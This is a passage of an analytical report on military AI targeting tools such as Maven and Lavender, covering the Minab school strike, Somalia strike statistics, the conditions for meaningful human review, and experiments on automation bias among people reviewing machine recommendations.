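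People can reverse many of these mistakes, as when GAO or a court makes an agency evaluate bids again, but doing so can be slow. Last cites GAO's finding that major weapons programmes now take nearly 12 years from start to first usable capability. If the Army dropped a requirement in 2025, realised its mistake in 2030 and started a major programme then, soldiers might wait until about 2042.

The Army would also have to notice the mistake, which is harder when a weapon was never developed than when a strike hits the wrong building and leaves ruins, bodies and witnesses, even if the attacker denies responsibility. The weapon's absence may become obvious only in a war, and even then it would be hard to connect a soldier's death with a requirements document that lapsed years earlier. Mistakenly rejecting a research proposal is also hard to detect, because nobody sees the results the work would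 have produced.

Tores could look for GPT-4's mistakes because people had already scored the proposals. Once evaluators stop reading the proposals that purchasing software rejects, they stop producing the evidence that would show which rejections were wrong, which makes the software harder to improve. An agency could keep some of that evidence by having people fully evaluate a random sample of rejected proposals, though this would take some of the time that the software was meant to save.

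## How reliable the targeting tools are

It is hard to say how often targeting tools are right, partly because people use "accuracy" to mean three different things. *Recognition* is whether the software identified an object correctly, for example as a lorry rather than a missile launcher. *Validity* is whether the object was a legitimate target at the moment of the attack. *Outcome* is whether the attack harmed the people it was supposed to harm, and how many others it harmed.

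### A vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance covered the compound, but Project Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) recounts the detection and attack in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, drawing on Katrina Manson's book about Maven.

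Barakat, a farm labourer in the vehicle, told the American broadcaster NPR that friends were driving him home from work at an olive press. The attack killed two friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation, but never released the results.

The software correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed. If Barakat's account is true, the vehicle was not a valid target, and detecting it contributed to the harm, because the three men would probably have got home if the software had missed them too. Nothing in the account suggests that the software judged whether the vehicle was hostile, so someone had to infer that during the raid.

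### Recognising a tank

The most widely quoted test results for Maven come from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which runs the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Manson first reported them for Bloomberg in February 2024. The corps's analysts correctly identified objects such as tanks 84% of the time. Maven did so about 60% of the time, and about 30% of the time in snow.

How bad 60% is depends on exactly what these percentages count, which is unclear. A program that only has to say whether a picture shows a tank could get 50% by guessing. If it also has to tell tanks from trucks, launchers and artillery, 60% is far better than guessing. The figures also don't show how often Maven reports a tank where there isn't one.

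The comparison with analysts can also mislead, because the results depend on how people and software divide the work. Suppose the percentages are recall, so that Maven finds 60 of every 100 tanks and an analyst who looks at every image finds 84. If both look at every image and their mistakes are unrelated, together they find about 94. If the analyst looks only at what Maven flags, they find about 50 (84% of 60), fewer than either would find alone.

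Maven can still help, because analysts rarely have time to look at every image. If they can look at only a tenth of the images, they will find about eight of the 100 tanks on their own. Finding 50 with Maven is much better, provided that nobody assumes the other 50 aren't there.

Maven's earliest models did much worse in unfamiliar places. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's article, repeats figures from Manson's book that put accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so a drop elsewhere is unsurprising. Although the book came out in 2026, these figures describe older software than the 2024 results do.

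No newer comparison between Maven and human analysts appears to be public. Image recognition has improved since 2024, so the 60% figure is weak evidence about the software that American forces used in Iran. But no public test results show that the newer software copes with snow, smoke or unfamiliar terrain.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The most detailed account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation syndicated in the Los Angeles Times. It draws on officials involved in the Department's inquiry and describes the strike as the American targeting error that has killed the most children this century.

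Counts of the dead from the airstrike on the Minab school vary. Human Rights Watch reports that Iranian authorities told The New York Times the attack killed at least 175 people. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives a figure of 168, also from Iranian authorities. Early announcements were confused. One gave a toll of at least 110 schoolchildren but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, which adds up to 120.

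In early April, Minab's prosecutor put the final death toll at 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, 15 of them aged six, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. These two counts nearly agree and are more detailed than the higher ones, so they are probably closer to the truth.

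The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, and its building had once been inside the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, in which a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

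An American analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Human Rights Watch cites a New York Times report that officers at Central Command, which ran the attack, worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

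According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, targeting staff also relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. An image from early 2019 should have shown the wall and the football pitch, so the imagery may have been older than reported or too coarse to show them.

Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. It is unclear whether an algorithm or a person selected it. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare target lists, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command had relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why anyone had expected this.

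The Defense Department's teams for preventing civilian harm never reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut them by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Their reviews had become routine in recent years but were not required. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

### People or software

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality.

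There is a good case for blaming people rather than AI. No one has reported that an algorithm misidentified a picture of the school as a barracks. People failed to correct the record for nearly a decade, cut the teams that might have asked questions, and demanded an attack on more than 1,000 targets in a day. The overreliance on AI that officials complained about would also be a human mistake, because staff trusted the software to do a job it was not doing.

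The software may still have made the mistake more likely. Staff had less time to notice anything odd, and old data can look more trustworthy on a tidy map that also shows drone video from the same day. It is hard to tell how much difference this made, because the error had already gone uncorrected for years when nobody was rushed.

A better detector would not have helped, because recognising a building does not show who uses it. It might even have made matters worse. If the database lists a two-storey military building and the software correctly finds a two-storey building there, an officer could think the match confirms the whole record, including the outdated part.

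The effect on a long list can be large even if sites rarely change. If a share *c* of military sites becomes civilian each year and nobody updates the database, the share of records that are wrong after *t* years is

1 − (1 − *c*)*ᵗ*

If *c* is 0.2%, about 2% of the records will be wrong after ten years, or 20 in a list of 1,000. Raising the detector's accuracy from 60% to 99% would not correct any of them and, if anything, would help the force find the 20 buildings with wrong records.

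Software can help with validity if it does a different job, such as warning that nobody has reviewed a record since 2016, or searching other systems for notes like the one from 2019. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-checks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, which is encouraging, though it is unclear how many it caught or missed. The addition suggests that the staff who expected such warnings in February did need them but were mistaken in thinking the software already provided them.

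A target list's accuracy rate doesn't measure how many people die from its errors. If the school in Minab had been the only mistake among the first day's 1,000 targets, the list would have been 99.9% correct, and the strike on the school would still have killed more than 150 people.

### The official findings on Minab

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission reported that it had reasonable grounds to consider the American strike on the school an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. It made the same finding about another strike that day, on a sports complex in Lamerd, which it said killed 22 civilians. Central Command denies responsibility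 for the Lamerd strike.

*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) summarises the finding on Minab as saying that the United States intentionally targeted a school building. This is true in that the missiles hit the intended building, but it does not mean that the planners knew it was a school. The mission criticised the United States for not doing everything feasible to verify that the building was a military target, a failure that it said "went beyond negligence". That criticism is compatible with the account of an outdated database.

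The White House and the State Department dismissed the report, and the United States has never publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had acknowledged in May that the Department's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev.

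The results of that inquiry are known only through anonymous officials, who said it had been nearly complete for months. CNN reported in July that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold back the full report until after the elections at the earliest. The report had apparently not come out by early December.

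The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Department to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. But the Department can put off that deadline by continuing to say, as it did in October, that the investigation is still under way.

### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether civilians are generally safer or less safe when a force uses these tools. *Maven's dawn*, an analysis by Shabibi, examines the question in Somalia, where the United States has been attacking the armed group al-Shabaab for more than a decade. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, published the analysis in November 2026 in partnership with The Intercept. Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase where American special forces were stationed, and Shabibi compared the two years before with the two years after.

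| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| **Strikes attributed to US forces** | 64 | 153 |
| **Minimum civilian deaths** | 25 | 79 |
| **Deaths per strike** | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| **Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries** | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. If the average number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average per strike accounts for the other 19.

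The higher toll per strike could be due to chance. About nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians in one period, and about 31 of 153 (one in five) did in the other. If the true risk to civilians had stayed the same, a gap at least that wide would appear roughly one time in four. The death counts are even less stable, since a single strike on a crowded house can add a dozen deaths.

According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars draws on official statements, news reports, photographs, videos and social media, so its counts depend on who reports from the area. Much of the information about strikes before 2019 came from another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. Some of the apparent change could therefore come from changes in reporting.

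A bigger problem is that the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. It also relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes, more deaths per strike, or both, even without the software.

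There is some evidence that the surge began before Maven. The War Horse, a news site about the American military, gives Airwars' count for 2016 as 19 strikes. If that count uses the same method as Shabibi's, about 45 of the 64 strikes in the first period took place in 2017, more than double the 2016 figure, and almost all of them came before Maven arrived. The pace rose again afterwards, to an average of about 76 strikes a year.

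Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes another investigation, which reviewed 884 American and coalition air operations, also using Airwars data. It linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and to the amount of civilian harm that commanders may accept.

Shabibi acknowledges these other factors and does not claim that Maven caused the deaths, but concludes that there is no evidence that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they would look much the same if Maven had prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more. A much better analysis would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Only the Department could do this, because the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified.

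### The claim that AI protects civilians

According to Bot Mutiny, a Palantir spokesperson asked about the Somalia figures said Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Israeli military similarly says its tools reduce mistakes.

The argument that software can make targeting more accurate is reasonable. People misidentify targets without AI, as in August 2021, when an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Software does not get tired, can search every frame of a video for children, and can compare a target with more records than an analyst has time to open. Analysts could use the time they save on collecting data to check it.

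There is little evidence that this happens in practice. Palantir's reply, as quoted, contains no figures. The new feature that re-checks intelligence is a better example because it reportedly caught real anomalies, but Palantir built it only after Minab. The best-known accuracy test of Maven found that the software did worse than analysts, and there is no human error rate to compare with Lavender's reported 10%.

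Defenders and critics may also be counting different things. Suppose a tool halves the number of civilians killed per strike but lets a force carry out three times as many strikes. The tool's maker could correctly report fewer civilian deaths per strike while a monitoring group correctly reported a 50% rise in total civilian deaths. Which figure matters more depends on what the force would have done without the tool. Civilians may be better off if the extra strikes replaced artillery fire on a town, but they are worse off if the force would otherwise have left those targets alone.

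### Why independent evidence is scarce

Outsiders can sometimes count the dead, but even this has become harder. US Africa Command, which runs the strikes in Somalia, stopped publishing casualty estimates in the spring of 2025 and called the pause temporary. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) reports that researchers at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center said the pause made independent verification essentially impossible. DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that the command had still not resumed publishing estimates in December 2026, when its count for the year had reached 104 strikes.

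Official figures and outside estimates of civilian deaths in Somalia differed widely. Al Jazeera's Arabic site, citing The Guardian, reports that Africa Command has acknowledged six over all its years of operations there, while Airwars estimates up to 170. Any targeting tool used there would therefore appear much more reliable under the official count than under Airwars's estimate.

In a report required by Congress, the Department acknowledged that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). But a death toll doesn't show whether the attackers misread an image, relied on an old record or knowingly accepted the risk to civilians, and these failures need different remedies.

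Testing could show how reliably the tools recognize targets before they are used to kill anyone. The Department's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new systems work in realistic conditions, and it does not answer to the people who develop them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and ended its use of contractors. He said the office had duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

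The cut came as the office's potential workload was growing. In 2026 the deputy secretary told the Department's leaders that the Maven Smart System would become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget and across the armed forces. That status could bring more formal testing, but the public might not see the results, because since early 2022 the office has included some of its annual report findings only in a restricted edition.

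## What counts as human review

Because there are so few public tests of targeting tools, much depends on the people who approve the targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" about killing and AI does not (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Witnesses at the September congressional hearing that Oliverio covered warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

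Approval works as a check only if the reviewer is more likely to reject a wrong target than a right one. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 names on a list are wrong, and a reviewer rejects every tenth name without looking at the evidence. That removes about 90 correct names and 10 wrong ones, so the list is still about 90% correct. The fact that a force's reviewers reject some targets therefore doesn't show that they catch mistakes.

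### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer without enough time to open the file has to trust whoever or whatever compiled it. The time needed depends on the question. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which proposed the five-second minimum for autonomous weapons, found that operators need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that more time helps, up to about seven seconds. Seven seconds may be enough to notice that a drone is heading for a bus, but not to find out who lives in a house.

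The reviewer also needs evidence other than the machine's output. Suppose software flags a phone because of its calls and movements, but the fighter who owned it has given it to his brother. An analyst could study the same calls and movements for an hour and still agree with the software, but comparing the brother's voice with a recording of the fighter might expose the mistake in a minute. If the software is wrong about 10% of names and an analyst with separate evidence misses a fifth of those errors, 2% of the names are wrongly approved. Without separate evidence, the figure may stay close to 10%.

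A reviewer must be competent to judge the evidence. A satellite image is no use to a commander who cannot tell a launcher from a crane. The reviewer also needs to know when the software tends to fail, for example in snow, but need not understand its code. DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that operators can do without that understanding, just as soldiers can fire mortars without understanding Newtonian physics.

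Poor design can cause trained people to make mistakes too. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, recounts how the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. Steering control had accidentally shifted to another station, which confused the crew. Investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen controls had made such errors more likely.

A reviewer who spots a mistake must also have the authority to refuse without penalty, or the target may be approved anyway. The penalty can be informal. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a 20-minute form and an argument with a superior, tired staff will approve doubtful cases. A refusal must also be final. If each reviewer catches a wrong nomination 80% of the time, and staff can resubmit rejected nominations to a second and then a third reviewer, the share of wrong nominations that get approved rises from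 20% to 49%.

The strike on the school in Minab may have involved a failure of this kind. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence beforehand. If so, people could raise the problem, but no one had to resolve it before the attack.

Nominations should not go ahead unless a reviewer approves them. If reviewers get through only 600 of 1,000 nominations before their shift ends, the other 400 should wait. If silence counts as consent, as in the Army's 30-day rule for old requirements, those 400 go ahead without review.

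Review can become a formality if any one of these conditions is missing. A reviewer can catch mistakes when all of them are met, though only experiments can show how often reviewers do.

### "Meaningful human control"

Campaigners and scholars usually call the goal "meaningful human control". DiNapoli traces the term to a 2014 briefing paper by Article 36, a British campaign group, for an international meeting on autonomous weapons. In the briefing paper's example, a person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on, without any other information, does not have meaningful human control.

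States have never agreed on a definition of human review. DiNapoli compares four proposals, from the advocacy group Article 36, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, a Washington think tank) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

| Proposal | Enough information | Enough time | Training or understanding | Ability to intervene |
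|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ICRAC, 2014** | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| **CNAS, 2015** | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| **Article 36, 2016** | Yes | "Timely" judgement | Not stated | Yes |
| **ICRC, 2017** | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Yes |

None of the four explicitly requires evidence from outside the machine, protection for someone who refuses, or a default of no action. The ability to intervene is a weaker safeguard than a default of no action, because an attack that continues unless somebody stops it will continue if the operator is distracted.

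These proposals were written for weapons, but Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) applies the term to every system used in military operations, including those that only recommend targets. It calls for limiting the systems' speed and scale to what users can mentally handle, and it lists training, information, time and procedures as necessary for judgement. These requirements come close to the conditions above, but the paper does not specify how many cases an hour would be too many.

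DiNapoli prefers a looser test, under which control is generally meaningful if a person can "understand and shape" the system's outcomes. DiNapoli sees the test's vagueness as a strength, like that of the "reasonable person" standard in negligence law. But courts have worked out what that standard means over many public cases, whereas most targeting decisions are secret and never reach a judge.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

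The United States has repeatedly rejected the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), instead requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people using them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force.

A weapon can meet that design standard even if its operators never use the judgement it allows. The directive separately requires operators to act with "appropriate care" and within the law of war. It covers competence fairly well by requiring training, realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. But it sets no minimum time for a decision. Human Rights Watch (2023) also criticised the Department for reusing the standard's wording from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

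A flexible word like "appropriate" is useful because a gun that shoots down missiles needs less human judgement per shot than a strike on a house. But flexibility works only if someone specifies the level of judgement for each use, and the directive's general wording does not. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it sets no level of judgement for a person approving targets in Maven.

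Several senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and nearly all the bills require some form of human control. According to Just Security, none of them fully defines that control or specifies how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs.

### Twenty seconds, "accept" and whole batches

The Israeli officer B. told Abraham that reviewers used the 20 seconds per name to check that the person was a man, often by listening to the voice. The army assumed that a woman on the list must be a mistake, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. B. described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check could still catch some errors, because the voice was evidence from outside Lavender's score. If 25 of the 100 wrong names in a list of 1,000 belonged to women, removing them would raise precision from 90%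 to about 92%. But the check could not catch a fighter's brother who was using the fighter's phone.

The army's procedure, rather than a lack of time, seems to have kept the check so short. B. also reported handling "dozens" of names a day, and at 20 seconds each, sixty names would take 20 minutes, though B. may have had many other duties. The sources said they had to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order, which also took away their authority to refuse. A separate examination of expected civilian harm still followed, but it would not show whether the person was a fighter.

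The Israeli military denies that review worked this way and says an analyst must independently examine each target. That rule would meet the need for separate evidence if officers followed it. But The Conversation reports that an Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all". Another of Abraham's sources defended skipping the work for junior militants, arguing that in war there is no time to build a case against every target. That argument defends accepting more mistakes, but it is not evidence that anyone reviewed the names.

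The American targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" is a less clear case. According to GZERO Media, the targeter had little idea why the software had flagged each possible target, and so probably lacked the evidence to judge it. The account does not establish how long each click took, whether the targeter could refuse freely, or how many of the targets were wrong. Accepting a possible target is not the same as ordering a strike, and somebody may have examined it properly later. The danger is that people at later stages see "accepted" and assume the targeter has already examined the target properly.

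Sometimes one approval covers a whole batch. "We didn't go through them one by one," B. said of the people whose houses the army bombed. Suppose an officer has to approve or reject a list of 500 names and knows from a sample that 10% are wrong. Without knowing which 50 names are wrong, the officer can only accept those mistakes or give up 450 valid targets. If staff thoroughly check 50 names at random, they will find about five mistakes and leave about 45 in the rest of the list. Sampling is a good way to identify a bad list, but it does little to protect someone wrongly included in a fairly good one.

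Choosing a threshold is a decision about how many errors to accept. The person who makes it may affect more lives than any reviewer, and may have plenty of time, expertise and authority, but cannot learn from setting a threshold that a particular phone has changed hands. To review the threshold, that person could examine a random sample of cases just above it, and do so again whenever it changes.

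### The time budget

Ten reviewers on 12-hour shifts have 7,200 minutes a day between them. With *R* reviewers working *H* hours each on *N* nominations, the average time for each nomination, in minutes, is

60*RH* / *N*

At 1,000 nominations a day, that gives 7.2 minutes for each. At 5,000, the capacity Manson attributes to Maven with language models, it gives about 86 seconds. Neither figure allows time for meals, rest or meetings.

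They also assume only one person reviews each nomination. An Israeli military spokesperson quoted by Space War said every intelligence target needs approval from an intelligence officer and a field commander. If the same ten reviewers had to give both approvals, they would have 3.6 minutes for each approval at 1,000 nominations and 43 seconds at 5,000.

At the average pace of the strikes in Iran, about 340 a day, the ten reviewers would have had 21 minutes for each target struck, less any time they spent on candidates they rejected. That could be enough for a building with a good, recent file, but probably not for one whose records contradict each other.

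Reviewers can also divide their time unevenly. If they spend two minutes on each of 800 easy cases, they have 28 minutes for each of the other 200. This is sensible if the cases that seem easy are easy. The school in Minab might have seemed like an easy case, because the database listed it as a military site.

A force that wants more time per case can hire more reviewers or nominate fewer targets. Giving each nomination half an hour would take 42 reviewers at 1,000 nominations a day and more than 200 at 5,000. A large military could staff this, but doing so would cancel much of the staff savings that make these tools attractive.

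Speeding up the other steps also puts pressure on review. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says Central Command has credited AI with cutting some processes from hours or days to as little as seconds. After that, a seven-minute review may be the slowest step left and the obvious one to shorten. The commander of Israel's Unit 8200 made this argument before the war in the book that described how to build a "target machine", complaining of a "human bottleneck" in approving targets as well as in finding them.

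### Checking the system instead of each target

Some people think the most important human review should happen earlier, when experts test the software, choose the categories of target and write the rules for using it. The experts have time to do this carefully, and one correction then can prevent the same mistake in thousands of cases. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the military has fielded a system, so a reviewer cannot make up for a screen that hides the evidence.

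DiNapoli argues that people can exert control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and that less control in one role requires more in another. On this view, a commander can control a targeting system without repeating all of its work.

Checking every case can also cause valid targets to be lost through mistaken rejections or delay. Suppose 950 of 1,000 nominations are correct, and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones but mistakenly reject 10% of the correct ones. They prevent 30 wrong attacks and lose 95 valid targets. A mobile launcher may also drive away or fire while the reviewers are deciding.

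The case for earlier review is strongest in missile defence. The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, which can land within seconds of detection. DiNapoli cites a former operator who said the person's role in such an engagement is close to the limit of human reaction time. If reviewers made the same mistakes as in the example above, 95 of 950 real rockets would reach the base. The target category is also unusually clear, because something falling towards a base on a rocket's path is very likely to be a rocket, and engineers can test that in advance.

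Directive 3000.09 makes an exception for much the same circumstances. A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive waives this requirement for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks that are very fast or come in overwhelming numbers. The exception covers only weapons that target objects, not people.

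Earlier review is a poor substitute when a target's validity depends on facts that can change after the test. A tester cannot know who will be carrying a phone next month. No test of Maven's image recognition could have shown that the database entry for the Minab site was out of date. Lavender had passed an early review, but the army could use the sample only to estimate roughly how many mistakes to expect, not to identify which names were mistakes. The ICRC likewise doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when an autonomous weapon selects and attacks its targets.

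DiNapoli suggests that a supervisor who cannot follow every drone in a swarm can still correct the swarm after seeing what some of the drones do, just as someone making popcorn can stop the microwave when the popcorn starts to burn. This works if the first mistakes do little harm, but a correction made after a drone has bombed a house comes too late for the people inside.

The objection that review takes too long is also weaker when the target is a house. According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army usually bombed people's homes at night. Some of the people it was after would have left before a longer review ended, but many would have been home again the next night. A launcher preparing to fire may justify a much shorter check, provided the reviewer has current evidence that it is a launcher.

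## Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

A reviewer with enough time, evidence and authority can still approve a wrong target. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other available information that should have led the person to reject it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, for example by approving an attack on a lorry that the software has labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm, for example by not looking for children near a building because the screen shows none.

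People can also distrust a reliable machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. This can be as deadly as too much trust. If software correctly warns that a building is a school, an officer who dismisses the warning may kill the people inside.

### How many errors survive review

Suppose a share *e* of nominations is wrong, and reviewers reject a share *c* of the wrong ones and a share *w* of the right ones. The share of approved targets that are wrong is then

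*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *w*)]

The table applies this to 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong (*e* = 0.10), with reviewers who reject 2% of the right ones (*w* = 0.02).

| Share of wrong nominations caught (*c*) | Wrong targets approved | Right targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2%** | 98 | 882 | 10.0% |
| **20%** | 80 | 882 | 8.3% |
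| **50%** | 50 | 882 | 5.4% |
| **80%** | 20 | 882 | 2.2% |

In the top row, reviewers do no better than if they rejected nominations at random. Automation bias lowers *c*, while algorithm aversion raises *w*. If very distrustful reviewers catch 80% of the wrong nominations but also reject 40% of the right ones, they still approve 20 wrong targets and reject 360 valid ones.

Even careful reviewers have a low *c* if most of the software's mistakes come from data the reviewers also rely on. Suppose 70 of the 100 wrong nominations come from outdated records or phones that have changed hands, and reviewers can't tell this from the files. A reviewer who catches all the other 30 has a *c* of only 0.3, and 7.4% of the approved targets are still wrong. The outdated record of the school in Minab was an error of this kind.

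Adding a second reviewer may not help. If two reviewers each catch 60% of the errors and their mistakes are unrelated, they catch 84% together. If they work from the same file and miss the same errors, they still catch only 60% together.

### Why people stop checking

Reviewers with a heavy workload are more likely to accept a target without checking it, because accepting takes almost no effort. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, an ethics paper about drones that accompany fighter jets, gives the example of a pilot who has to choose quickly from a list of targets and overlooks the one civilian aircraft on it.

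The machine's answer also affects how people look at the evidence. An analyst who sees a blurred shape labelled "launcher" may look for features of a launcher and find some, although the same shape might have looked like a crane without the label. Psychologists call this anchoring.

Rare errors are harder to catch because people get used to the machine being right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This could cancel the benefit of better software. If an upgrade cuts wrong nominations from 100 to 50 per 1,000, but reviewers relax and catch 40% of them instead of 80%, wrong approvals rise from 20 to 30.

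Finally, people lose skills they don't use. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot switched off. The crew stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the concern that automation had left pilots with too little practice flying in difficult conditions. Analysts who only confirm the software's labels could similarly become worse at reading images, and so worse at noticing when a label is wrong.

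### Experiments with random advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten aircraft, with 10 seconds for each of the easier ones and 7 for each of the harder ones. In most rounds, the participant then saw an opinion attributed to a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change the answer. The opinion was right or wrong at random, even when the participant had read that its source had undergone "extensive testing and training".

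Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice would contradict them only about half the time, so they probably changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements.

The estimated chance of switching after AI advice varied with participants' knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for those with the least, peaked at 25% for those with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about a technology, and that more knowledge corrects this.

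But a switch is not necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The curve is therefore good evidence of who relies on AI, but weaker evidence of who relies on it too much.

The effect of time pressure is also unclear. Participants switched about three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft.

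*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested people in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked as enemies and four as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants said which it had been, with accuracy clearly better than chance. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

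| | University sample | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 135 | 423 |
| **Accuracy of first answers** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| **Answers reversed when the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| **Final accuracy when the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had this effect even when it didn't look human. Online participants reversed 65% of their answers when a plain machine disagreed through a text box, and 68% when an expressive humanoid did. Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the agreement was meaningless.

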